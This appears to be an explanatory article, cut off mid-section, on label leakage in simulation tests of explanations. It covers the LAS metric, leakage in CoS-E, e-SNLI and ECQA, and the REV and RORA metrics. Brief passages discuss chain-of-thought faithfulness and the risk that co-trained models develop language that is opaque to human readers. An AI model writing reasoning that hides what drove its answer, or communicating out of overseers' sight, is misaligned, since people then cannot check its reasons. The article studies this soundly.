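# Label Leakage in Simulation Tests of Explanations, and Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability

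## What a simulation test measures and how an explanation can give the answer away

A simulation test scores explanations of a machine-learning model. An observer receives an input and an explanation of the model's output on that input, then tries to predict the output. The more the explanation helps, the higher it scores. Researchers in natural language processing mostly apply the test to free-text rationales, which are explanations that a person or a model writes in ordinary sentences.

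In a simulation test, an explanation can state or hint at the model's output, so the observer predicts it easily without learning anything about why the model produced it. Researchers call this flaw label leakage and have responded in roughly four ways. Some adjust the score, some count only the new information in an explanation, some keep explanations away from the inputs on which they test the observer, and some accept that good explanations reveal the answer.

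### The test and its score

The task model is the model whose outputs need explaining. It receives an input, such as a multiple-choice question, and predicts a label, such as one of the answer options. This label can differ from the gold label, which is the correct answer given in the dataset. The simulator is a person or second model that tries to predict the task model's label, so if the task model gets a question wrong, a simulator that answers it correctly fails on that question.

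Older ways of scoring explanations ignored this difference. Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020) point out in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability* that most earlier work compared a model's explanations with human-written ones, usually using BLEU, which measures how many short word sequences two texts share. If the gold label is A but the model predicts B, BLEU will still favour an explanation that argues for A, because it resembles the human-written one.

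Simulation accuracy is the share of cases in which the simulator predicts the task model's label:

$$\mathrm{Acc}(\hat{y}\mid x,\hat{e})=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbb{1}[\hat{y}_i\mid x_i,\hat{e}_i]$$

Here $x_i$ is an input, $\hat{y}_i$ the task model's label and $\hat{e}_i$ the explanation. The bracket equals 1 if the simulator predicts $\hat{y}_i$ from whatever stands to the right of the bar, and 0 if it does not. A high value may only mean that the questions were easy, so researchers also run the simulator without the explanation and subtract. The difference is the explanation gain:

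$$\mathrm{Acc}(\hat{y}\mid x,\hat{e})-\mathrm{Acc}(\hat{y}\mid x)$$

If a simulator predicts 700 of 1,000 labels correctly from the questions alone and 850 once it also has the explanations, the gain is 15 percentage points. For a single case the gain is 1, 0 or −1. Hase and colleagues give an example of −1 in which the question is when people buy more products and the label is "economic boom". The human explanation is "being able to use", the text of a wrong option, and their simulator answered correctly without the explanation but incorrectly with it.

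Because human simulators are slow and expensive, Hase and colleagues trained T5-Base, a text-to-text language model with 220 million parameters, as the simulator to predict the task model's labels. During training they randomly hid the input or the explanation so that one simulator could predict from the input alone, the explanation alone, or both. Without this step, the simulator relied so heavily on explanations that it did worse on inputs alone than a model trained only on inputs. That artificial weakness would inflate every measured gain from explanations.

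### One question, four rationales

CoS-E, a collection of human explanations for commonsense questions, includes the question of what would not be true of a basketball with a hole in it that had kept its general shape. The options are "punctured", "popular in america", "full of air", "gone" and "round". Suppose the task model predicts "full of air", and a simulator given only the question guesses "gone", reasoning that a ball that has kept its shape must still be there. The simulator then receives one of four rationales.

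| Rationale | Text | Gives a reason? | Names the label? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare restatement | The answer is full of air. | No | Yes |
| Vacuous rationale | A basketball with a hole in it that had kept its general shape would not be full of air. | No | Yes |
| Reason without the label | Air cannot stay in any object that has a hole in it. | Yes | No |
| Reason ending in the label | Air cannot stay in any object that has a hole in it, so the ball would not be full of air. | Yes | Yes |

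A crowd worker wrote the reason without the label; the others are made up for comparison. The bare restatement and the full argument that ends in the label both correct the simulator's guess, for a gain of 1 each, so neither simulation accuracy nor the gain can distinguish them. The reason that never names the label may do worse than the bare restatement, because the simulator still has to take the last step from "air cannot stay" to "full of air" and might get it wrong.

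Chen, Brahman and colleagues (2022) illustrate this point in *REV* with the vacuous rationale, which they define as a sentence that combines the question and the label into one statement. For the question "Where can personal mushrooms be kept fresh?", a vacuous rationale is "Personal mushrooms can be kept fresh in the refrigerator." This sentence is true and reads like an explanation, and it predicts the label perfectly. Their criticism applies to any score that subtracts accuracy without the rationale from accuracy with it.

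The simulator can be right for three reasons, which Hase and colleagues draw as a causal diagram. The input alone may be enough, the explanation may reveal the label, or the explanation's content may help the simulator infer the label from the input. Only the third counts in the explanation's favor. Subtracting the simulator's accuracy on inputs alone accounts for the questions it could answer without an explanation, but the remaining gain still mixes the effects of leakage and content. Hase and colleagues therefore built the LAS metric to hold leakage fixed while measuring the gain.

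A rationale can give a good reason for an answer that isn't the reason the task model chose it. The model may have picked "full of air" because the phrase often appeared near "basketball" in its training text. If so, all four rationales would still get the same scores.

### The datasets, and what leakage looks like in them

Most of the evidence on leakage in free-text rationales comes from three collections of human explanations. One is CoS-E (Common Sense Explanations), which Rajani, McCann and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Explain Yourself! Leveraging Language Models for Commonsense Reasoning* and built on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice question set. Crowdworkers on Mechanical Turk received a question, its options and the gold answer, highlighted the words in the question that mattered, and wrote a short explanation. Version 1.0 has three options per question and version 1.11 has five.

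Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2018) had done something similar in *e-SNLI* for natural language inference, where a model reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and labels their relation as entailment (the premise implies the hypothesis), contradiction or neutral. Some 6,300 workers explained the labels of SNLI, a corpus of about 570,000 such pairs. In the third collection, ECQA, Shourya Aggarwal and colleagues (2021) tried to write better explanations for the CommonsenseQA questions. Their explanations argue for the correct option and against each of the others.

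The workers who wrote the explanations in CoS-E and e-SNLI knew the gold label beforehand. They explained why that label is right, which is not quite the same as explaining why a model chose it. When researchers run a simulation test on these explanations, they treat the human annotator as the task model.

The simplest way for an explanation to leak the label is to state it word for word. Rajani and colleagues found the gold answer in 58% of the explanations in CoS-E version 1.0. Some of these explanations contain nothing else of substance. For a question about where to find clothes that aren't pants, one worker just rearranged the question's words around the option "dress shop".

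An explanation can also give away the label by paraphrasing it. For example, one question asks what made a drunk man hard to understand. The label is "slurred speech," and the explanation is "People who are drunk have difficulty speaking." A search for the label's words would miss this, but a reader would notice it. Still, it is debatable whether the explanation restates the label or gives a reason for it.

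An explanation can also give the answer away by ruling out the other options. Many CoS-E explanations mention wrong options, and Rajani and colleagues found annotators explaining by elimination. ECQA rationales rule out wrong options by design. For a question about whom one waits alongside in a reception area, the ECQA sentence rules out a motel, a hotel, a chair and a hospital, which gives away the remaining option, "people", without stating it.

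The order of sentences in ECQA's rationales is also a cue to the answer, though a subtler one. Sun, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2022), in *Investigating the Benefits of Free-Form Rationales*, noticed that every ECQA rationale discusses the correct option before the wrong ones. They trained T5 to answer the questions with rationales attached to 5% of the training examples. At test time, the model got 93.94% right with the rationales in their original order and 76.66% with the sentences shuffled. A model trained on shuffled rationales got roughly 86% either way. So a good part of the 93.94% came from sentence position, which has nothing to do with commonsense.

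The labels in e-SNLI are names of relations, and workers rarely need to write a word like "entailment" in an explanation. Instead, the sentence pattern reveals the label. Camburu and colleagues found workers using fixed templates, with "[premise] implies [hypothesis]" for entailment, "Just because [premise] doesn't mean [hypothesis]" for neutral pairs, and "It can either be [premise] or [hypothesis]" for contradictions. A reader can tell the label from the template alone. Camburu and colleagues searched the whole dataset for explanations within a small edit distance of a template and had workers rewrite the 11% that matched.

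This removed the least informative explanations but barely reduced the leakage. A classifier that read only the explanation, without the premise or hypothesis, still predicted the label correctly 96.83% of the time. Camburu and colleagues presented this as an advantage, because it meant that a model could sensibly write an explanation first and derive the label from it. They added that an explanation can be compatible with more than one label, though their annotators seldom wrote such explanations. For example, "A woman is a person" explains both why "A woman is in the park" entails "A person is in the park" and why it contradicts "There is no person in the park".

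### Explaining before the label or after it

Models that learn from these datasets can produce explanations in two ways. A reasoning model generates the explanation without being given the label. Rajani and colleagues gave a language model (the original GPT) the question and options followed by "commonsense says", then passed the explanation it generated to a separate classifier that chose an option. A rationalizing model generates the explanation conditioned on the label, using a prompt that includes the chosen option and then the word "because".

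A rationalizing model already has the label when it writes its explanation, so it can simply copy the label into the explanation. It should therefore score well on simulation accuracy, and it did in the experiments of Hase and colleagues. They built two reasoning models and two rationalizing models from T5 and had a T5 simulator predict each one's labels. On SNLI, the simulator's accuracy was 99.97% and 99.84% for the rationalizing models and 93.72% and 93.87% for the reasoning models. On CommonsenseQA, it was 92.31% and 88.53% for the rationalizing models and 81.05% and 82.21% for the reasoning models. Human explanations scored 98.36% on SNLI and 90.11% on CommonsenseQA, lower than the better rationalizing model on both. The accuracy figures can't rule out that this model scored higher by repeating its answer in its explanations.

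Reasoning models can leak the answer too. When Rajani and colleagues asked Mechanical Turk workers to guess the answer from a generated explanation without seeing the question, the workers were right 42% of the time for both reasoning and rationalizing explanations. The two sets of explanations were often identical or differed only in word order or in which option they named. The generator was weak by later standards, and its rationalizations may have been too garbled to leak the answer effectively.

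### How often human explanations leak

Hase and colleagues estimated that human explanations leak the label about 85% of the time in CoS-E and about 97% of the time in e-SNLI, based on how often their T5 simulator could predict the label from the explanation alone. With three possible answers, a blind guess is right a third of the time, so some of those correct predictions were lucky guesses. If the simulator guessed blindly whenever an explanation revealed nothing, the true CoS-E rate would be nearer 78%, while the e-SNLI rate would barely change. T5 also missed some leaks. Three of the paper's authors simulated 600 cases by hand, and they could name the label from the explanation alone in 87 of the 214 cases that T5 had marked as non-leaking.

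The earlier CoS-E results of Rajani and colleagues partly fit with this. A BERT classifier trained on the explanations picked the gold answer 84.5% of the time without seeing the question, while crowd workers picked it 52% of the time from the same kind of text. Without a direct test, I think the classifier did better because it had learned the annotators' habits from thousands of explanations, whereas each worker saw only a few, with no training.

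The version of the dataset also matters. Sun and colleagues used CoS-E version 1.11, which has five options per question and many junk explanations. The sentence "Rivers flow trough valleys" is the explanation for 119 of the 1,221 questions in its development set and fits perhaps one of them. Hase and colleagues had chosen version 1.0 for this reason. When Sun and colleagues gave workers only the rationale and the options, and allowed them to answer "cannot tell", the workers found the answer in 43% of cases for CoS-E and 78% for ECQA, the more careful dataset.

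Sun and colleagues also examined whether a rationale supplies background knowledge that a person could use to understand the answer. Their abstract reports that 88% of ECQA rationales do and that 93% of CoS-E rationales do not. The introduction has these percentages nearly the other way round, with 93% of ECQA rationales and 12% of CoS-E rationales adding information. The results in the body, which come from three separate exercises, don't fully match either pair.

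In one comparison, three workers per question looked at 120 questions with the correct answer and both rationales, and chose which rationale added background knowledge. By majority vote, 85.8% of the ECQA rationales did, against 30.0% for CoS-E. Agreement between workers was moderate (a Fleiss' kappa of 0.43, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). The results also seem to have depended on which rationales were shown together. When Sun and colleagues later repeated the exercise on the same 120 questions, pairing each human rationale with one generated by T5, the shares were about 63% for ECQA and 46% for CoS-E.

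In another test, workers compared 100 human rationales from each dataset with vacuous ones written by the researchers, and picked the one they would use to explain the answer to someone without the background knowledge. They preferred the ECQA rationale 73% of the time. For CoS-E, they preferred the human rationale 3% of the time, the vacuous one 5% of the time, and neither 92% of the time.

One author sorted all 1,221 CoS-E development rationales by hand, and three co-authors checked a sample of 100. The sorting showed that 88.45% of them added no background knowledge, and the remaining 11.55% seems to be the source of the introduction's 12%. ECQA does better than CoS-E in every comparison between the two, and I trust that ordering much more than any single percentage.

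Sun and colleagues also used the hand-sorted groups to test the basketball example at scale. They took the T5 model trained with CoS-E rationales on 5% of its examples and measured its accuracy on each group. The model was predicting gold labels, so the dataset again takes the place of the task model.

| CoS-E rationales | Share of the set | T5 accuracy with the rationale |
|---|---|---|
| Leak the answer, no background knowledge | 44.80% | 89.03% |
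| Leak the answer, with background knowledge | 6.72% | 87.40% |
| Background knowledge, no leak | 4.83% | 59.89% |
| Neither | 43.65% | 54.72% |

The same model scored 53.78% across the whole set when given the questions without rationales. Rationales that leaked the answer helped it equally whether or not they explained anything, and both kinds helped far more than rationales that gave a reason without revealing the answer. That last group has only 59 questions, so its figure is rough.

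Sun and colleagues call the 59.89% a 47% improvement, which overstates the gain. They compare it with 40.68%, the score of a model trained without rationales but given one with each test question. Given only the questions, that model scored 57.00% over the whole set. Better evidence that a non-leaking reason can help comes from QuaRTz, a dataset of questions about physical and other relationships. Each question comes with a general statement of knowledge that the dataset's creators made sure did not reveal the answer. T5 scored 70.88% without the statements, 81.51% when every training question had one, and 67.86% when only 5% did. Learning to use a reason took far more training than learning to use a leaked answer.

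## Adjusting the score for leakage with the LAS metric

Hase and colleagues want to know whether the content of an explanation helps the simulator, even if the explanation also leaks the label. They do not regard leakage as a fault, since people leak the label in most of the explanations they write, and a score that failed every leaking explanation would fail nearly all of e-SNLI. Their metric, leakage-adjusted simulatability (LAS), sorts explanations into leaking and non-leaking groups, measures the explanation gain in each, and averages the two gains with equal weight.

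### Leakage as a separate causal path

In the causal diagram of Hase and colleagues, an explanation can lead the simulator to a correct prediction through its content or by leaking the label. Subtracting the simulator's accuracy on inputs alone leaves both effects in the score. The content and the leak are in the same text, so the simulator takes in both when it reads the explanation.

A standard method in causal inference separates the effects of two causes that tend to occur together by holding one of them fixed. Suppose coffee drinkers get lung cancer more often than other people, and also smoke more. To find out whether coffee does any harm, researchers compare drinkers with non-drinkers separately among smokers and among non-smokers, then average the two results. Smoking can't produce the difference within either group, because either everyone in it smokes or nobody does. Hase and colleagues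 treat leakage like smoking in this example. They measure the gain separately for leaking and non-leaking explanations, which is meant to block the path from the leak to the correct prediction.

Leakage is harder to measure than smoking, which researchers can ask people about. Hase and colleagues use the same proxy as in their estimates for human explanations, counting an explanation as leaking if the simulator can predict the label from the explanation alone.

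The stand-in can wrongly count an explanation as a leak when the simulator gets the answer by following the explanation's reasoning. In the basketball example, "Air cannot stay in any object that has a hole in it" never names the label, but a simulator choosing among the options could still pick "full of air" from that sentence alone. The sentence would then count as a leak. Hase and colleagues found that the stand-in usually, but far from always, agreed with their own attempts to guess labels from explanations.

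### The formula

For each case the simulator makes three predictions: from the input and explanation together, from the input alone, and from the explanation alone. The prediction from the explanation alone sets the leakage indicator $k_i=\mathbb{1}[\hat{y}_i\mid\hat{e}_i]$, which is 1 if the simulator gets the label right and 0 if it doesn't. The other two predictions give the gain for that case, $d_i$, which is 1 if the explanation corrects the simulator's prediction, −1 if it turns a right prediction into a wrong one, and 0 if it makes no difference. Averaging the gains within each group, and then averaging the groups, gives LAS:

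$$\mathrm{LAS}_0=\frac{1}{n_0}\sum_{i:k_i=0}d_i$$

$$\mathrm{LAS}_1=\frac{1}{n_1}\sum_{i:k_i=1}d_i$$

$$\mathrm{LAS}=\frac{1}{2}\left(\mathrm{LAS}_0+\mathrm{LAS}_1\right)$$

Here $n_0$ is the number of non-leaking cases and $n_1$ is the number of leaking ones. Hase and colleagues report the scores in percentage points, so LAS can range from −100 to 100.

They weight the groups equally to avoid favoring the larger one. This choice matters more than it may seem. If they had weighted each group by its size, the average would simply be the ordinary explanation gain over all cases. A little algebra gives the difference between the two scores, with $N$ as the total number of cases:

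$$\mathrm{LAS}-\text{gain}=\left(\frac{1}{2}-\frac{n_0}{N}\right)\left(\mathrm{LAS}_0-\mathrm{LAS}_1\right)$$

LAS differs from the ordinary gain only because it weights the leaking and nonleaking groups equally. The two scores are the same if exactly half the explanations leak, or if explanations help equally in both groups. Usually, most explanations leak and the leaking ones help more, so LAS is lower. One can read LAS as the gain a researcher would see if half the explanations leaked and the gain within each group stayed the same.

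The leakage indicator is binary, although some explanations leak the label more strongly than others. Hase and colleagues could have used the simulator's probability for the label instead, but T5's probabilities were a poor measure of its confidence because they clustered just above one third, which is chance level with three options. As a check, they rescaled the probabilities to match how often T5 was right, sorted the explanations into 2 to 100 bins by degree of leakage, and averaged over the bins. The scores typically changed by less than a point and the ranking of the models almost always stayed the same, so the binary split seems harmless, at least on their data.

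### A worked example

Suppose a test has 1,000 cases, and 850 of the explanations leak.

| Group | Cases | Right with the explanation | Right without it | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaking | 850 | 840 | 680 | 18.8 points |
| Non-leaking | 150 | 90 | 99 | −6.0 points |
| All | 1,000 | 930 | 779 | 15.1 points |

The ordinary gain is 15.1 points. LAS is the average of 18.8 and −6.0, or 6.4. On the non-leaking cases, the simulator makes nine fewer correct predictions with explanations than without them. This lowers the ordinary gain by 0.9 points but lowers LAS by 3 points, because LAS gives each non-leaking case nearly six times as much weight as a leaking one.

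The 18.8 points in the leaking group still include the effect of the leak. The coffee comparison fails here because a smoker who gives up coffee still smokes, whereas a simulator that loses the explanation also loses the leak. The comparison in the leaking group is therefore between a simulator that has been given the answer and one that hasn't. If all 850 explanations had only restated the label, the group's gain would have been at least as large. Equal weighting only stops that group from supplying more than half of the score.

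One published example shows how easily a leaking explanation can get the highest score. John finds his old water hose near his car, and the question asks whether he found it in a garden shed, a hardware store or a garage. One of the models that Hase and colleagues trained explained its answer with "garage is the only place where you can find old water hoses." That is false, and would be a poor reason even if true. With T5 as the simulator, the explanation was classified as leaking and changed a wrong prediction to a right one, for a gain of 1. The human simulators also marked it as leaking, but its gain with them was 0.

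Now suppose all 1,000 explanations leak. The non-leaking group is empty, so $n_0=0$ and $\mathrm{LAS}_0$ is zero divided by zero, which leaves LAS undefined. Using the leaking group's gain by itself doesn't help, because that group contains every case, so its gain is just the ordinary gain with no adjustment for leakage.

When almost all explanations leak, LAS can be computed but is close to meaningless. Suppose 999 explanations leak, with a gain of 20 points, and one does not. The gain for that one explanation can only be −100, 0 or 100 points, so LAS is −40, 10 or 60 depending on a single case.

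LAS would be undefined for a model that gave its label as its whole explanation. In contrast, the first condition that Chan, Nie and colleagues (2022) set for a good rationale score in *FRAME* is that no rationale should score higher than the label itself, because nothing can be more consistent with a label than that label. The disagreement is partly about what the score is for, since Chan and colleagues are measuring how consistent a rationale is with a label. They concede that a rationale consisting of the label reveals very little about how a model reasons.

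### One simulator for three predictions

LAS depends on how the simulator's predictions differ when it sees the input, the explanation, or both, so the simulator has to predict about as well as it can in each case. Hase and colleagues therefore hid the input or the explanation in some of the T5 simulator's training examples.

Most explanations give away the label, so a simulator that always sees them learns to rely little on the question. In the worked example, such a simulator might predict 600 labels from the questions instead of 779. The gain would then rise from 15.1 points to 33 with the same explanations.

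Hase and colleagues hid each part at different rates for the two datasets. For SNLI, 40% of the training weight went to the input and explanation together, 40% to the input alone and 20% to the explanation alone. For CommonsenseQA, half went to the two together and half to the input alone. They chose the weights that gave the highest sum of the simulator's accuracy on inputs alone and on explanations alone, as long as its accuracy on both together stayed within a point of its best. The CommonsenseQA simulator was therefore not trained to predict from explanations alone, although that prediction decides whether an explanation counts as leaking. This may be one reason why T5 missed some of the leaks that the researchers found by hand.

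Chan and colleagues think it is hard for one model to learn to predict both with and without the rationale, so they train two separate simulators, each of which needs only ordinary training on one kind of input. However, the two predictions can then also differ because the models differ, whereas a single simulator uses the same weights for both. Neither approach has an obvious advantage, and LAS could work with either.

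Chan and colleagues' larger objection concerns pretraining. T5 is pretrained on a large amount of text, so it can answer many questions without an explanation, which leaves less for the explanation to add. To measure how much an explanation could add, they used the task model's label as the rationale, which should produce the largest possible gain. With pretrained T5 simulators, in a setup they describe as close in spirit to that of Hase and colleagues, the gain was 9.10 points on e-SNLI and 18.60 on CoS-E version 1.0. With simulators trained from random weights, the gains were 54.77 and 23.83. They prefer starting from random weights and note that this can be combined with LAS, but they also note that a simulator without pretraining may reason less like the task model.

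The 9.10-point figure helps interpret LAS scores on SNLI because it implies that a pretrained simulator already predicts around 91% of the labels from the sentence pairs. Even a perfect explanation could therefore raise its overall accuracy by only about 9 points.

Sia, Belyy and colleagues (2022), in *Logical Satisfiability of Counterfactuals for Faithful Explanations in NLI*, object that scores of this kind depend on the simulator, so the same explanation of the same model can receive two different scores. LAS values did change when Hase and colleagues tried other random seeds and another simulator.

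### Results on SNLI and CommonsenseQA

Hase and colleagues scored human explanations and the explanations of four task models, all built from T5-Base. Each model's name shows whether it is reasoning (RE) or rationalizing (RA), and whether it is serial-task (ST) or multi-task (MT). In the serial-task setup, one model writes explanations and another reads them to choose an answer. In the multi-task setup, one model does both.

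ST-RE follows the approach of Rajani and colleagues. MT-RA follows Camburu and colleagues in predicting a label and then explaining it. MT-RE is the same kind of model, but it generates its explanation without using its own prediction. ST-RA, which was new, generates a separate explanation in support of each answer option, and a classifier then scores the options together with their explanations and picks the best.

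The table gives LAS, with 95% confidence intervals, and simulation accuracy for each set of explanations. Hase and colleagues calculated the intervals by resampling the test cases. The SNLI scores are for the test set, but the CommonsenseQA scores are for the development set because nobody has collected human explanations for the CommonsenseQA test questions.

| Explanations | LAS, SNLI | Simulation accuracy, SNLI | LAS, CommonsenseQA | Simulation accuracy, CommonsenseQA |
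|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 4.31 ± 1.97 | 98.36% | 14.73 ± 3.84 | 90.11% |
| ST-RA | 6.74 ± 4.53 | 99.84% | 10.32 ± 3.39 | 88.53% |
| MT-RA | 4.34 ± 4.12 | 99.97% | −1.31 ± 4.04 | 92.31% |
| ST-RE | 0.55 ± 0.87 | 93.87% | 3.76 ± 1.83 | 82.21% |
| MT-RE | −15.83 ± 1.81 | 93.72% | −7.07 ± 3.59 | 81.05% |

These models are from 2020, and for SNLI they were trained on only a tenth of the available data. We can learn how the metric behaves from the scores, but very little about how well current models explain themselves.

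On CommonsenseQA, MT-RA has the highest simulation accuracy in the table, above the human explanations, but its LAS is slightly below zero. ST-RA has a lower simulation accuracy and a much higher LAS, so the adjustment changes which model looks best. ST-RA's LAS is close to the human score on both datasets, and the intervals overlap. This means the two had a similar effect on a T5 simulator, but Hase and colleagues note that it doesn't make ST-RA's explanations as good as human ones in every respect.

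Rationalizing models score higher than their reasoning counterparts on both datasets, and MT-RE does worst by a wide margin. Hase and colleagues trace its negative scores to the non-leaking explanations, which tend to mislead the simulator. This can happen because MT-RE predicts the label and writes the explanation in separate steps, and neither step has access to the other's result. For example, it could label a pair of sentences neutral and then write "A man is not a woman", which is how an annotator would explain a contradiction. A simulator that relies on the explanation would then wrongly predict "contradiction".

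An explanation like that goes into the non-leaking group because the simulator can't get the task model's label from it. The non-leaking group in LAS therefore includes both explanations that reveal no label and explanations that point to a label the task model didn't choose. The second kind can push the group's gain far below zero. Since the group gets half the weight however small it is, a minority of misleading explanations is enough to make LAS negative, even when simulation accuracy is above 93%.

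ST-RE's explanations tend to leak the label when the simulator could already guess it from the input, so the leak adds little to the gain. On SNLI, ST-RE's score is barely distinguishable from zero.

BLEU would have missed nearly all of the differences in LAS. On SNLI, the four models' BLEU scores lie between 19.41 and 20.94, while their LAS scores differ by as much as 22 points. Generating explanations also did not clearly reduce task accuracy. A T5 that only answered questions got 88.14% on SNLI and 68.84% on CommonsenseQA. The largest drops among the explaining models were 0.47 and 2.10 points, respectively, and neither was statistically significant.

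### Why MT-RA scores 99.97% and 4.34

On SNLI, a simulator that reads MT-RA's explanations correctly predicts all but about three of the 9,824 labels. LAS for the same explanations is only 4.34 because of two features of the metric.

SNLI is easy to simulate. If the simulator predicts about 91% of the labels from the sentences alone, raising its accuracy to 99.97% is a gain of only about 9 points.

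The other is the equal weighting of the two groups. MT-RA writes each explanation after choosing its label, and nearly every explanation reveals that label, so the non-leaking group is tiny. It still counts for half of the score. Suppose the group had five cases, and the simulator got all five right with or without the explanation. Their gain would be 0, and LAS would be half of 9, or 4.5, which is close to the published 4.34. This reconstruction uses a made-up group size, and other combinations would also give the published figure.

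It does show how sensitive the score is to single examples. If the explanation had misled the simulator in one of those five cases, the group's gain would be −20 points and LAS would be about −5.5. The published interval of ±4.12 is nearly five times as wide as the one for ST-RE on the same test set. On the SNLI development set, MT-RA scored 2.70, with an interval of ±8.59. Hase and colleagues note that the intervals widen when the non-leaking group is very small.

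Half of MT-RA's score of 4.34 depends on very few cases, and the other half doesn't measure whether an explanation reasons well or repeats the label. The score therefore doesn't show that the explanations have little content.

The result for CommonsenseQA is somewhat more reliable, because about 14% of MT-RA's explanations there do not leak. The LAS score is −1.31 ± 4.04 on the development set and 2.25 ± 4.60 on the test set. Neither is clearly different from zero, though a simulation accuracy of 92% would lead a reader to expect much higher scores.

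### Training a model to explain without leaking

Models learn to write explanations by imitating human ones, and most human explanations leak the label. Hase and colleagues therefore tried to train for what LAS measures. They set up a game between a task model, either MT-RE or MT-RA, and a simulator that learns at the same time. Both are trained so that the simulator predicts the task model's label, and a penalty discourages the task model from restating the label in its explanation.

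The task model continues to learn the task and to imitate human explanations. The game adds a third loss, which depends on the simulator's probabilities $p_\phi$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{exp}=-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big(\alpha\log p_\phi(\hat{y}_i\mid x_i,\hat{e}_i)-(1-\alpha)\log p_\phi(\hat{y}_i\mid\hat{e}_i)\Big)$$

The loss falls as the simulator becomes more confident of the label given both the input and the explanation, and rises as it becomes more confident given the explanation alone. The weight $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, balances the two terms. Training optimizes this loss only with respect to the explanations, so it does not reward the task model for changing its answers to make them easier for the simulator to predict.

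An explanation is a string of separate words, and a tiny change to the model's weights usually changes no word at all, so there is no slope for ordinary gradient training to follow. Hase and colleagues tried two ways around this. In approximate SGD, the model picks its most likely word as usual, but the training step treats that choice as if it were a smooth mixture of all the possible words. The other method, REINFORCE, is a form of reinforcement learning. It gives each explanation a reward and makes the well-rewarded ones more likely. The reward resembles the loss but uses plain probabilities:

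$$r_i=\alpha\,p_\phi(\hat{y}_i\mid x_i,\hat{e}_i)-(1-\alpha)\,p_\phi(\hat{y}_i\mid\hat{e}_i)$$

They used $\alpha=0.8$ for REINFORCE on both datasets. At that setting, an explanation that restates the label and raises both probabilities to 0.99 earns a reward of 0.59. An explanation that makes the simulator 95% sure of the label with the question, but only 40% sure without it, earns 0.68. If the 95% drops to 80%, the reward falls to 0.56, less than the restatement earns. The reward therefore favors a non-leaking explanation only if it is also very effective. With $\alpha=0.5$, a restatement would earn nothing. Hase and colleagues chose the value that gave the highest LAS, which for SGD was 0.8 on CommonsenseQA and 0.9 on SNLI, so their tuning favored a mild penalty.

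| Task model and dataset | LAS before the game | LAS after SGD | LAS after REINFORCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| MT-RE, SNLI | −15.83 ± 1.81 | −10.08 ± 1.72 | −10.80 ± 1.51 |
| MT-RA, SNLI | 4.34 ± 4.12 | 3.03 ± 4.72 | −0.61 ± 0.45 |
| MT-RE, CommonsenseQA | −7.07 ± 3.59 | −6.32 ± 3.27 | −5.04 ± 3.55 |
| MT-RA, CommonsenseQA | −1.31 ± 4.04 | 3.08 ± 3.79 | −9.15 ± 2.95 |

SGD reduced leakage. For MT-RA on CommonsenseQA, the share of explanations that leaked fell from 85.58% to 75.21%. Simulation accuracy also fell, from 92.31% to 87.68%, as expected when fewer explanations leak the answer. LAS rose by about 4 points, which was not statistically significant. Of the four changes in LAS under SGD, only the one for MT-RE on SNLI was significant, and those explanations still scored −10.08 after the improvement.

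The REINFORCE results are harder to interpret, since training was unstable and Hase and colleagues advise caution. In REINFORCE training, the explanation loss had 95% of the total weight, and the task loss and the loss for imitating human explanations had 2.5% each. MT-RA's BLEU score on SNLI fell from 19.41 to 9.83, so its explanations had become much less like human ones. SGD also lowered BLEU, but by less.

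That movement could itself be a problem, because two models that train together can settle on uses of language that work for them but not for a human reader. Hase and colleagues raise this possibility, and they had already found that people and T5 differ as simulators. A higher LAS after the game might then mean only that the task model had learned to write explanations that suit T5. The researchers partly guarded against this by training with T5-Small, which has 60 million parameters, and scoring with a newly trained T5-Base. The two models are closely related, though, and the check doesn't test whether the explanations work for human readers.

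### What has replaced the penalty since 2020

Researchers still use LAS occasionally. *How Interpretable are Reasoning Explanations from Prompting Large Language Models?* (2024) applies it to explanations that large language models write in response to prompts. Recent work mostly uses counterfactual simulation, in which the simulator sees the explanation for one input and predicts the label on a changed one. For example, Hong and Roth (2026), in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, show the simulator the model's original answer with and without the explanation, and then ask it about a different question.

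Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, describe the 2020 game as an earlier attempt to train models to give explanations that help a simulator. Their new method rewards a model's written reasoning if a simulator can use it to predict the model's answer to a changed question. The loss has no term for leakage. They compare the result with that of a simulator that sees the original answer but not the reasoning, so reasoning that only repeats the answer gives no improvement.

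They trained models of up to 235 billion parameters, about a thousand times the size of T5-Base. In one set of experiments, they added a cue to the question, such as a remark that the user thinks the answer is no, and the simulator had to predict what the model would have answered without it. Training raised the simulator's score by about 35 points on a measure that combines how often it catches cases where the cue changed the answer and how well it avoids false alarms. On SNLI, the share of these cases it caught rose from 12% to 87%.

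With more general changes to the question, the gain was about 2 points. On two of the four datasets in that experiment, even this gain came from the model's answers becoming easier to predict, and the reasoning was no more helpful than before.

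## Counting only new information with the REV and RORA metrics

LAS sorts explanations by whether they leak the label, but a leaking explanation still gets full credit for a correct prediction that came only from the leak. Some researchers would instead give an explanation credit only for what it adds to the question and the label. By this standard, "A basketball with a hole in it that had kept its general shape would not be full of air" adds nothing and should score about zero, even though it predicts the label perfectly. "Air cannot stay in any object that has a hole in it" should score more because it adds a fact about air.

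Two metrics apply this view. Hanjie Chen and colleagues proposed REV (Rationale Evaluation with conditional V-information). Jiang, Lu and colleagues (2024), including Chen, proposed an alternative, RORA, partly because they thought REV was flawed. Both metrics measure how much usable information an explanation carries about the label, a quantity Yilun Xu and colleagues defined in 2020.

### Usable information

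Claude Shannon's standard measure of information does not depend on who is reading. An encrypted explanation carries as much Shannon information about the label as the plain text, because a reader with unlimited computing power could break the code. Usable information counts only what a particular kind of reader can extract. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) points out that encrypting a text lowers its usable information and that decryption raises it again.

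The reader is a family of models, written $\mathcal{V}$, such as every model that a researcher could get by fine-tuning T5. For each case, a model gives the true label $y$ some probability $p$ and pays a penalty of $-\log p$. The penalty is zero if the model is certain of the true label and grows as $p$ falls. The lowest average penalty that any model in the family can reach after reading some text $C$ is the conditional $\mathcal{V}$-entropy:

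$$H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y\mid C)=\inf_{f\in\mathcal{V}}\mathbb{E}\big[-\log f[c](y)\big]$$

The usable information in a rationale $R$, for a reader that already has $C$, is the amount by which $R$ lowers this penalty:

$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(R\to Y\mid C)=H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y\mid C)-H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y\mid C,R)$$

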